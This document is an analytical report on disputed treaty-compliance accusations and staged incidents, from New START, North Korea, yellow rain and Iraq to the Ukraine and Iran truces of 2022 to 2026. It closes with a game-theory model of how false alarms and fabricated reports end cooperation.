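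Each side also had a more ordinary complaint about compliance. Russia had argued for years that the United States had removed some bombers and submarine launch tubes from the count without converting them irreversibly. A month before the suspension, the State Department had found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. Russia then stopped taking part in the treaty's verification and consultations (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2023).

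Russia suspended New START instead of using its withdrawal clause, which required three months' notice. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, and suspension let it stop inspections without being the country that ended the treaty. The United States called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty had no provision for one. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that inspections and required data exchanges had been largely dormant since 2023, although both sides said they were keeping to the limits.

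New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021, so neither needed to accuse the other of a violation to end it. Trump still called it a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, instead said that an extension would not have been in American interests even if it had been legal, because the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

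Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not commit. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the United States for the treaty's lapse, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026).

Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports another accusation from the same week. American officials said a deal with Russia alone was no longer enough and accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denied. Such an accusation is hard to prove or disprove because the international network of sensors may miss a very small underground explosion.

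The treaty was replaced mostly by talk. A reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months would have run out in August (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to another Sputnik article (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but that does not commit any of them to a limit.

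### North Korea and the admission nobody can replay

The Agreed Framework of 1994 was a political deal between the United States and North Korea, not a treaty. North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

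In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The next day Kang Sok-ju, the first vice foreign minister, gave a defiant answer that the American delegation took as an admission. North Korea later said he had admitted nothing and only claimed a right to nuclear weapons and to something more powerful. The two delegations spoke through interpreters and never published an agreed transcript.

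It was also debatable which promise the programme broke. The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium plants but addressed uranium enrichment only indirectly, by committing the North to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants.

The deal collapsed within three months. The consortium suspended the oil shipments in November, and in December North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors. In January it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It claimed that it had already served almost all of the required three months' notice in 1993, before it suspended an earlier withdrawal.

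Later evidence supports part of the American charge. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to buy enrichment equipment, but only moderate confidence that the programme was continuing. In 2010 the North Koreans showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern enrichment plant and said it held 2,000 centrifuges. The programme was therefore real, but the 2010 plant does not show how far the work had got in 2002. Either way, the response did harm, because North Korea went back to producing plutonium and tested a plutonium bomb in 2006.

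### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, said he had physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies in South-East Asia were using poisons made from fungi. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. Such attacks would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also bans toxin weapons.

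A few samples tested positive, and most of those results came from a single university laboratory. British government scientists tested their own samples and found no such poisons. The yellow spots consisted mainly of pollen, and many of the grains were hollow, as if something had digested them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, concluded with several colleagues that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in flight in large groups. In 1984 they went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of droppings. When American officials interviewed refugees again, many of the accounts were second-hand or inconsistent.

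The error was probably honest. The Hmong had fled a real war, many had lost relatives, and officials had some reason to believe them. Haig can be faulted for announcing the result before other laboratories had repeated it. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and a few analysts still defend it. The United States also stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention, although the convention has no inspections and Haig was alleging about as serious a breach as possible.

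### Germ warfare in Korea

The Chinese and North Korean charge of 1952 is harder to explain as a mistake. That February, during the armistice talks at Panmunjom, the two governments accused the United States of spreading plague, cholera and other diseases by dropping infected insects. They refused a Red Cross investigation, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution requesting one. Instead they invited sympathetic foreigners. A commission of scientists led by Joseph Needham, a British biochemist, visited that summer and endorsed the charge, relying mainly on witnesses, specimens and reports that its hosts provided. Captured American airmen had also confessed, but they withdrew their confessions after returning home.

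In 1998 a Japanese newspaper published extracts from twelve Soviet documents, most of them from the spring of 1953, just after Stalin's death. Soviet officials who had worked in North Korea describe helping the authorities prepare false infected areas before foreign delegations arrived. In one document, the Soviet leadership tells Mao Zedong that it was misled and that the accusations that the United States had used biological weapons in Korea were fictitious. If the documents are genuine, foreign investigators visited staged sites and reported what they saw in good faith.

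Nobody outside the archive has been able to check the originals. Historians have worked from typed versions of a researcher's handwritten copies. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, two Canadian historians who believe that the United States did use germ weapons, raised this problem. They also reasonably questioned the date, since Stalin's successors were fighting each other that spring and one faction could use the affair against another. That rivalry could explain why someone collected the testimony, but it does not make the testimony false.

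Support came from the Chinese side in 2013, when a Chinese journal published an essay by Wu Zhili, who had headed the Chinese army's medical service in Korea. Wu called the whole affair a false alarm. He wrote that frontline troops had reported insects on the snow, that his staff found no sign of an attack, and that Beijing had by then announced one to the world, so the staff had to make the evidence fit. If Wu is right, the alarm was an honest mistake, and the staging came later, to protect an accusation the leaders could no longer take back. The misreporting that Hanyok alleges in the Gulf of Tonkin also followed an honest mistake.

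The charge had propaganda value, but it did not release anyone from an agreement. The fighting had not yet stopped, so there was no ceasefire to leave. Talks continued, and the two sides signed an armistice in July 1953.

### Iraq: a ceasefire with disarmament terms

The UN Security Council ended the Gulf War of 1991 with Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres and anything it could use to build a nuclear weapon, and it had to let inspectors check. A formal ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted these terms, so hiding banned weapons also breached the ceasefire.

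Iraq violated the terms by concealing its biological weapons programme until 1995 and repeatedly obstructing inspectors. It had also deceived the IAEA before the war. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, because inspections then focused on facilities that governments had declared. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for not cooperating.

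In November 2002 the UN Security Council stated in Resolution 1441 that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Inspectors returned that month. They found no stockpiles, but they ruled that one type of missile had flown farther than allowed in tests. On 1 March 2003 Iraq began destroying those missiles under the inspectors' supervision.

The American and British legal case rested on Resolution 678, which in 1990 had authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The two governments argued that the ceasefire had only suspended this authority and that a material breach revived it. They had justified air strikes in the 1990s in the same way. Opponents answered that the Security Council had decided on the ceasefire, so only the Council could end it. When the Council adopted Resolution 1441, the American ambassador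 himself had said that it contained no "automaticity" about the use of force.

On 7 March 2003, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that a reasonable case could be made for the revival argument, but that a new resolution would be the safest course. Ten days later, he published a short answer to Parliament that said the authority to use force had revived and left out his doubts.

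The forged papers appeared to show that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium. Rocco Martino, an Italian who dealt in information, offered them to a journalist, who gave copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst soon suspected a hoax. Even so, President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

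The IAEA received copies of the papers in February. Its staff compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and found obvious errors. One letter dated 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March, thirteen days before the invasion began, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic".

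This exposure did not change the outcome, although it was fast, public and correct and came from the body with the most authority to make it. By March the papers were a small part of the argument for war. Secretary of State Colin Powell had not mentioned uranium from Africa in his February presentation to the Council. He had instead described mobile germ laboratories, relying on an Iraqi defector who later admitted making them up. Congress had authorised force in October, and the troops were in place. Britain stood by its uranium claim, saying it had other sources, and an official British review accepted this in 2004. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

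Nobody has established who forged the papers, and no inquiry has found that the American or British government did. Iraq is therefore a poor example of a government manufacturing its own pretext. The two governments could point to a real history of Iraqi violations, and they added claims from others that they wanted to believe and did not check carefully enough.

### Agreements that nobody checks

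The inspectors in Iraq could expose the forgery because the ceasefire terms provided for inspections. Many arms control agreements have no such provision. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight.

The figure comes from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a working group there classified the content of each agreement in detail, releasing a first version in 2024 and an extended one in 2025. Wan and colleagues sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the top level, someone has the right to check what states do. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, the parties can only raise concerns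 with each other, and at the fourth there is no oversight. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same database and counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Together, the two counts suggest that about a quarter of the agreements have verification, around 50 have no oversight, and the rest fall in between.

The percentage is rough. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and counts every agreement equally, so a minor nineteenth-century pact weighs as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A heading in the article refers to 40 percent of "weapons", but the analysis counts agreements. The top level of oversight is also looser than its description suggests. Wan and colleagues describe it as checking by an independent body, but Chennery and colleagues found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. States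 can also monitor compliance when an agreement's text provides for no oversight. Baker points out that Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to check some of their treaties. The data also contain small errors. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, warn that some of the participation figures differ from current UN records.

Strong verification did not keep states from leaving. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the 31 verified agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and to inspectors' access. START I (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49) scored highest, and all four have since expired or collapsed. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19 and is still in force. Rivals insist on the most inspection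 where they trust each other least, and the scores depend on weights the team chose, so this pattern does not mean that inspections make agreements fragile.

Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failure and detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. Such a system, where it works, makes it easier to refute false charges and prove true ones. With no oversight, an accuser may have little proof, but the accused also has no accepted way to clear itself.

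### Would a staged incident have helped?

A government willing to take the blame for leaving an agreement does not need to accuse the other side of breaking it. In December 2001 President Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. He cited terrorists and hostile states that were seeking missiles, and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. In May 2018 President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. His chief complaint was about the deal's terms. Allies objected to both exits but could not stop them.

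States can leave an arms control agreement more easily when there is a compliance dispute that outsiders cannot settle. In 2019 America's NATO allies accepted the finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty and supported the US withdrawal, while Russia could still deny the violation to everyone else. Russia used its own complaints in much the same way in 2023. In both cases the unresolved dispute already gave the government a justification. A fake missile test or staged attack would have added little, and if somebody had exposed it, the government would have lost a good argument.

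A compliance dispute does not by itself make a government leave a treaty. The United States stayed in the INF Treaty for more than four years after finding that Russia's 9M729 missile violated it, and never left the Biological Weapons Convention over its yellow rain charge against the Soviet Union. In both cases it had decided that the treaty was worth keeping. The 9M729 finding became a reason to leave the INF Treaty only when a president wanted to leave.

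Iraq is the hardest case for the argument, because ending that ceasefire meant an invasion. Blair needed a vote in Parliament, and the British and American governments both wanted allies and a majority in the Security Council. False evidence was most prominent here, probably because leaders were asking the most of other people. But even in Iraq, the legal argument relied on breaches that the Council had already declared and did not depend on the papers from Niger.

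These are only a handful of cases, and any of them could involve undetected staging. But the debris in Ukraine makes staging unlikely for the INF Treaty, and North Korea's own display makes it unlikely for enrichment. Unclear compliance and a notice clause have therefore been enough for states to leave nuclear treaties. A government has more reason to stage an incident when it leaves a truce, because it has to order soldiers to shoot and may want to show them, within hours, that somebody shot at them first.

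## Current conflicts: disputed incidents during truces and talks, 2022 to 2026

On 29 December 2025 Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones to attack one of President Putin's residences, and said it would change its position in the peace talks in response. No general ceasefire was in place, but an alleged attack can wreck negotiations as easily as it can wreck a truce. Foreign governments could check the claim within days, while the talks were still going on, so this case is a better test than the older ones of whether quick exposure makes any difference.

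### The drones over Novgorod

The residence is at Valdai, in the Novgorod region north-west of Moscow. The day before the accusation, President Zelensky had met President Trump in Florida. Zelensky said a 20-point peace plan was 90 percent ready, with only territory and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant unresolved. The Kremlin agreed that the talks were in their final stages.

Hallam, Hubenko and Tamsut (2025), in *Russia says Ukraine attacked Putin's residence, Kyiv denies*, recorded the statements of 29 December as they came in. Foreign Minister Lavrov said Ukraine had attacked the residence and threatened retaliation. Putin told Trump about the alleged attack by phone, and his aide Yuri Ushakov said "Russia's position will be reviewed". Trump told reporters he was "very angry", but when asked about evidence he said "We'll find out." Zelensky called the story a complete fabrication and predicted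 that Russia would use it to justify new attacks on Kyiv.

Russia's count of the drones changed during the day. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington noted that Russia's Defence Ministry had that morning reported shooting down 41 drones over the Novgorod region, not the 91 Lavrov claimed. In the evening the ministry reached 91 by adding 49 over the Bryansk region and one over Smolensk. But Bryansk is about 435 kilometres from Valdai and has military targets, so a drone there was not necessarily heading for the residence. Russian opposition sources also reported that people around Valdai had heard neither drones nor air defences that night, although they usually do.

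On 30 December, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said he did not think there "should be any evidence" of such a large attack, and left questions about debris to the military. He said Russia would harden its position but stay in the talks. Trump was already less sure of the story. When a reporter asked whether American intelligence had detected a strike, he answered that maybe the attack had not taken place (Hubenko, Tamsut and Sobhan, 2025, *Ukraine updates*).

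A day later Russia's Defence Ministry published a map of the drones' supposed flight paths and a video of a downed aircraft. The ministry said the house was undamaged and Putin had been elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *Trump Says He Doesn't Believe Ukraine Struck Putin Residence* (2026). On 1 January the head of Russian military intelligence, Igor Kostyukov, gave the American embassy in Moscow a drone's controller and what he said was its decrypted route. The Kyiv Independent said in *CIA rejects Putin's claim of Ukrainian attack on his residence* that it could not verify either.

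This was Russia's strongest evidence, because a genuine flight plan would include the destination. But Russia had held the drone for three days, and no outsider could confirm that the controller came from an aircraft shot down that night or that its memory was unaltered. The map was weaker evidence. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin's Valdai Residence* (2026) pointed out that more than half of the drones on it had come down hundreds of kilometres from Valdai, and that the ministry did not explain how it knew where they were going.

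On 31 December the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an unnamed American official, that the CIA had concluded Ukraine was aiming at a military facility elsewhere in the Novgorod region, far from Valdai. The same day Schifrin, Cuevas and Sagalyn of PBS, the American public broadcaster, confirmed the finding with an official, and a source told them that the CIA's director had briefed Trump. Trump shared a newspaper editorial that blamed Russia for blocking peace. On 4 January he told reporters "I don't believe that strike happened", adding that something unrelated had happened "fairly nearby" (The Star, *Trump says he doesn't believe Ukraine struck Putin residence*, 2026).

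The Americans accepted that Ukrainian drones had flown into the region but disagreed with Russia about their target. Senior European officials called the story a "false flag", but that is the wrong term, since nobody has suggested that Russia flew the drones. If the CIA is right, there was a real attack on a military site, and Russia claimed it had a different target.

The CIA has not published its evidence, and some of it may have come from Ukraine. But French officials also found no solid evidence for the claim after checking with their partners, and Trump had believed Putin at first, so he was not looking for a reason to side with Kyiv. It is harder to show that Putin lied to him than that the claim was false. Angela Stent, a former American intelligence officer for Russia, told PBS that Russian intelligence would normally know where drones were heading, but that someone might have misreported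 it to Putin.

### Did the talks suffer?

Russia never said what its harder position was. Lavrov repeated demands from 2021 and 2022, including Ukrainian neutrality and recognition of Russia's annexations. ISW thought Moscow might use the drone claim to reject later peace proposals. That is plausible, but Russia had been making the same demands for years, so nobody can tell what effect the claim had on its position.

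The meetings continued. European security advisers discussed the 20-point plan on 3 January (Berry and Majumdar, 2026, *Ukraine updates*), and American, Ukrainian and Russian delegations met in Abu Dhabi later that month. There is no sign that the accusation did lasting harm to the talks, though they might have moved faster without it.

On 9 January, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at western Ukraine and said it was retaliating for the alleged attack on the residence, even though Trump had changed his mind and rejected the claim five days earlier. His rejection mattered for the talks, where Russia wanted something from him, but Russia did not need his approval for the strike.

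### February 2022: exposure before the invasion

Before Russia's full invasion, eastern Ukraine had a conditional truce under the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015. Both sides broke it often. On 3 February 2022 American officials warned that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade. The officials released no footage or intercepts. An article in The Conversation said reporters were right to be sceptical, since the American military had defended a drone strike in Kabul the previous August as "righteous" before admitting that it had killed an innocent man and members of his family.

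No film closely matching the warning appeared. The warning may have stopped it, or Russia may have considered the idea and dropped it. Stories of other incidents appeared in the two weeks before the invasion, including a car bombing and an alleged Ukrainian attempt to blow up a chemical storage site, both in separatist territory.

Open-source investigators, who work from public material such as videos and satellite photographs, found problems with several of these stories. On 18 February the leaders of the two separatist "republics" announced an urgent evacuation of civilians to Russia, but the files of their video messages had a creation date of 16 February, so they had apparently recorded them two days early. The video of the supposed saboteurs at the chemical store had a creation date of 8 February, ten days before its release, and the sound of some of its explosions matched a YouTube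 clip from 2010. Bellingcat, one such group of investigators, also examined footage of a roadside bombing that had supposedly killed civilians. A forensic specialist told the group that one of the skulls had a cut like those made in an autopsy, which suggests that someone had placed a corpse at the scene.

A file date alone is weak evidence, because a camera's clock can be wrong and people can edit the date. The early dates on both leaders' messages are harder to explain as an accident, and the autopsy cut does not depend on a clock. This does not mean that every incident in Donbas was fake. International monitors recorded a sharp rise in real shelling that week, but their counts did not establish who had started it.

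The investigators published most of this within hours or days. Even so, Putin recognised the two republics on 21 February, said the next day that the Minsk agreements no longer existed, and invaded on 24 February. By then Russia had massed well over 100,000 troops on the border. The Conversation noted that Putin's speech justifying the invasion mentioned the recent fighting in Donbas almost as an afterthought, among many older grievances, and concluded that the Kremlin did not much care how foreigners saw it. That may also be why the videos were so careless, since few Russian television viewers were likely to read Bellingcat's findings.

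The American warnings still helped, because foreign governments and journalists were expecting the stories and treated them with suspicion. Western sanctions followed quickly, but the invasion was so blatant that it's impossible to say how much the warnings contributed.

### The energy truce and the Sudzha gas station

There was a narrow truce in Ukraine in March 2025. On 18 March Putin agreed in a call with Trump to stop striking energy facilities for 30 days, and Zelensky accepted the idea the next day, but the two sides never signed a common text. The White House first said the truce covered "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin said "energy infrastructure", which covers much less. The Kremlin later published a list of protected facilities and said that if one side violated the truce, the other could consider itself free of it.

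The first serious accusation came within three days, after a fire broke out on the night of 20 March at a gas metering station near Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region. The station had handled Russian gas bound for Europe until transit through Ukraine ended that January. Ukrainian troops had captured the area in August 2024 and were now retreating from it. Russia said they had blown up the station as they left. Ukraine's General Staff denied it and said Russian forces had shelled the station to discredit Ukraine. A week later Russia said Ukrainian rockets had nearly destroyed the station, which Ukraine also denied.

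Videos showed a large fire at the station, but not whose shell or charge started it. No independent investigator could visit because the station was close to the front line. Ukraine might have wanted to deny Russia the equipment, and Russia might have wanted a violation to complain about. There is not enough evidence to confirm either side's account.

Russia said it reserved the right to leave the truce, but it did not formally leave. Both governments sent Washington lists of alleged violations, and in mid-April the Kremlin said the 30 days were over and that Putin had given no new orders. If someone staged the fire to end the truce, they gained little, since the truce was due to expire a few weeks later.

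### How the US-Iran truce broke down

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, mediated by Pakistan, to end the fighting. It reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, and gave the parties 60 days to negotiate a final settlement.

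The trouble began within days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump says Iran ceasefire is ‘OVER.’ Did it ever really start?*. On 20 June Iran said it was closing the strait again because Israel was still bombing Hezbollah in Lebanon. Iran thought the memorandum covered Lebanon, but the Americans disagreed. According to the United States, an Iranian drone attacked a commercial ship off Oman on 25 June. The Americans bombed Iran's coast the next day, and Iran soon fired missiles at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain.

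Each government could therefore name a different first violation. Gândul's *Iranul acuză SUA de „încălcare flagrantă” a acordului de pace* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the American strikes a flagrant breach of the memorandum's first article. Vice President Vance answered that the United States had honoured the ceasefire and that Iran could call if it disagreed about how the memorandum applied. According to ABC News' *New attacks raise questions about what comes next in the Iran war* (2026), an official involved in the mediation told the Associated Press that Washington was also angry about slow nuclear talks, while Tehran complained about the strait and about Israel's failure to withdraw from Lebanon.

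On the night of 6 July, attackers hit three commercial ships near the strait, including a Qatari gas tanker. The United States blamed Iran and struck more than 80 targets within about a day. On 8 July Trump said of the ceasefire, "I think it's over". Two days later he declared it over but agreed to further talks.

According to Business Today's *'We made a mistake'*, American officials then told reporters that Iran had privately said "We screwed up" and blamed an "errant" faction that wanted to derail the negotiations. In public Iran never confirmed hitting the ships and denied asking for talks. The Times of Israel's *Iran hardliners launched Hormuz attacks in defiance of leaders, undermining US deal* summarises a September New York Times report that Iranian investigators had traced the attack to Hossein Taeb, a cleric and former intelligence chief who opposed the deal. President Pezeshkian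 was reportedly furious, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs much of Iran's military, denied authorising the strikes. But some generals claimed in private that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had approved them. The sources are unnamed, and people around Pezeshkian have good reason to blame a rival.

If the account is right, this was a real Iranian attack and the Americans blamed the correct country, but the attackers were Iranians who wanted to end the truce, had no authority to do so, and attacked the ships so that the United States would end it. Attribution at sea usually identifies only the country that fired. In this case it was more important to know who gave the order, which no outside sensor could determine.

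Officials cited in AsiaOne's *US demands Iran publicly state that Strait of Hormuz is open* said Trump did not care that a hard-line faction was responsible and wanted Iran to face consequences whoever was behind the attack. A reasonable argument for this position is that if "rogue elements" were an accepted excuse, any government could attack and then use it. But the position also lets any faction with a few drones end an agreement that both governments want to keep.

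It is unclear how much the American government still wanted this agreement. Bluewin's *Trump Reiterates* noted that the talks had stalled before the July attacks, and at the NATO summit Trump said he was not sure he wanted a deal. The ship attacks may have been partly a pretext for him, but he kept negotiating, which he would probably not have done if he had only wanted to get out.

### Iran's false-flag allegations

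Iranian officials had been warning of false flags since early in the war. In March foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei suggested that the United States had copied an Iranian drone and used it in an attack on Oman. He also said that Iran's forces "declare every target they attack", according to News' *Iran warns of 'false flag attacks' by US, Israel* (2026). That statement seems inconsistent with Iran's reported private admission in July to ship attacks that it never acknowledged in public. In August, when accused of firing two ballistic missiles towards the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Iran again warned of false flags, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects UAE’s missile claim, warns of ‘false-flag operations’* (2026).

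The October allegations mainly concerned a passenger plane. On 30 September the Omani co-pilot of a Flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with an axe and tried to take control. Passengers restrained him, and a reserve crew landed the plane in Saudi Arabia. The next day a reporter asked Trump whether Iran was involved. He said yes, "based on what I'm hearing", but added that his team was still working on it. He said Iran would be "hit very hard" if it was involved (Zee News, *Iran claims Netanyahu, UAE President plotted flydubai false flag operation*). He offered no evidence, and Israeli officials later said the co-pilot seemed to have acted alone (ABP Live, *‘Worn-Out Tactic’*).

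On 4 October Baghaei rejected the suggestion of an Iranian link as a false flag built on "fabricated evidence". He said the same about a suspected plot against an American base at RAF Fairford in England. Iran's state-owned Press TV accused Israel's prime minister and the UAE's president of staging the cockpit attack, partly to help the prime minister in an election that month. ABP Live's *‘False Flag’ Or Terror Attack?* noted that Press TV gave no proof. The UAE's attorney general called the attack an attempted "terrorist act", but as of early October investigators had not established any connection with Iran.

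The attack was real, with an injured captain and a plane full of witnesses, but it is not known whether anyone sent the co-pilot. Nobody has shown that Iran did, or that Israel and the UAE did. Iran had a fair complaint about Trump's remark. Trend's *Iran rejects unfounded accusations over regional attacks* quotes Baghaei as saying at the end of November that accusations against Iran had no legal basis without evidence, a standard that Press TV's own charge also fails.

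A government accused of an attack risks very little by calling it a false flag. A guilty government would make the same denial as an innocent one, so outsiders learn almost nothing from it. After several such denials, outsiders may also find it harder to believe a true one.

### Who checked, and what changed

| Claim | Who checked it | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian attacks in Donbas, February 2022 | Open-source investigators | Hours to days | Russia invaded anyway |
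| Ukrainian destruction of the Sudzha gas station, March 2025 | Nobody with access to the site | No independent finding | The truce ran out in April |
| Ukrainian drones aimed at Putin's residence, December 2025 | The CIA and French officials | Two to three days | Trump changed his mind and talks continued |
| Iranian attacks on three ships, July 2026 | Iran's own investigators, according to unnamed officials | Private admission within four days, details in September | The United States had already struck |
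| Israeli and Emirati staging of the Flydubai attack, October 2026 | The UAE and other governments | No proof of staging by early October | Neither side withdrew its accusation |

Speed alone explains little of this. Investigators exposed the Donbas videos about as fast as the CIA checked the Novgorod story, but in 2022 they were contradicting a government that had its army in place. The CIA reported to a president who could ask it for an answer and had not yet decided what to do about the talks.

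In July 2026 the United States bombed Iran first and heard the explanation only afterwards, when Iran was already shooting back. A pause of three or four days might have given Iran's president time to deal with the people who attacked the ships, but it might also have given the attackers time to hit more ships.

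## Models and experiments: when a false accusation can end cooperation

Waiting for the facts after an alleged attack and hitting back at once both have drawbacks, which game theory can roughly quantify. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Here, two governments have a truce, and in each round (a month, say) each either keeps it or cheats. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

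In a single round, cheating always scores more than cooperating, with 5 points instead of 3 if the other side cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it cheats. Over many rounds, a government that cheats in one round can lose the truce in later ones. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, which is the weight a government gives to the next round's points compared with this round's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, a point in the round after that 0.81, and so on. Three points in every round forever are then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, and one point in every round is worth 10.

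### A truce that ends at the first report

Under the strictest rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both governments keep the truce until somebody reports a violation, and then both cheat forever. A government that cheats in the first round gets 5 points then and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Keeping the truce is worth 30, so neither government has a reason to cheat.

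Now suppose that even when both comply, there is a probability p in each round that a report of a violation appears anyway, and that both governments act on it. The value of keeping the truce, V, is 3 points now plus 0.9 times whatever comes next. That is V again if there was no alarm, and 10 if there was one:

V = 3 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) × V + p × 10]

Solving this gives V = (3 + 9p) / (0.1 + 0.9p). With a false alarm in 5 percent of rounds, the truce is worth about 23.8, and the first alarm comes after 20 rounds on average. At 20 percent, it is worth about 17.1, and the first alarm comes after 5 rounds on average. Most truces end sooner than these averages, and at 5 percent more than half are over by round 14.

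Both values are still above 14. With these payoffs, keeping the truce beats cheating until the false alarm rate reaches about 44 percent, and by then the truce would last only two or three rounds. So false alarms can cut a strict truce short at rates far below the level that would give anyone a reason to cheat.

A fabricated report has the same effect as a false alarm. If it succeeds once, both sides drop from 23.8 to 10, and they stay there even if the report is later found to be false, because the rule has no way to restore cooperation. The safety of a strict truce therefore depends on its least reliable report.

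But it is not obvious who would want to fabricate an incident. A government with these payoffs loses as much as its victim when the truce ends. If it fires first and pretends to be retaliating, it gets 14, the same as it would get by cheating openly. The pretence doesn't fool the other player either. Both Finland and whoever ordered the shelling at Mainila knew that Finnish guns had not fired. An honest false alarm misleads at least one of the two governments, but a government that stages an incident mostly wants to mislead people outside the game, such as its own parliament, its allies or neutral states. If outsiders are not the target, the fabricator must be a third party or a government that already prefers fighting to the truce.

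### What forgiveness costs

The obvious remedy is a more forgiving rule, such as suspending the truce for a fixed time after a report and then resuming it. With these payoffs, a one-round suspension is slightly too short to deter cheating. Even without false alarms, a cheater would get 5, then 1, then return to the truce, which is worth 30.2 in total, compared with 30 for complying. A two-round suspension lowers the value of cheating to 28.6, which is enough to deter it.

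Another option is to ignore a single report and end the truce only after reports in two consecutive rounds. This makes accidental breakdowns much rarer. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the truce lasts 420 rounds on average instead of 20, and at 20 percent it lasts 30 rounds instead of 5. But a government can now cheat in every other round, and its cheating alone never triggers the penalty. With no false alarms, the cheater's payoff is 40.5, while the government that keeps complying gets about 14.

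The table compares the three rules, assuming that monitors always detect real cheating. The cheating columns show the results of a cheater's best strategy, which is to cheat immediately under the strict rule, once under the suspension rule, and every other round under the tolerant rule.

| Rule after a reported violation | Keeping the truce, 5% false alarms | Cheating, 5% | Keeping the truce, 20% false alarms | Cheating, 20% |
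|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the truce for good | 23.8 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| Suspend it for two rounds, then resume | 28.4 | 27.4 | 24.90 | 24.86 |
| End it only after two reports in a row | 29.6 | 35.2 | 25.7 | 26.5 |

The suspension rule recovers most of the value lost to false alarms and still makes cheating unprofitable, though only barely at 20 percent. The tolerant rule is worth more to two honest governments but gives them little reason to stay honest. Oddly, false alarms reduce the temptation to cheat, because once a government has cheated, a single false alarm would end the truce.

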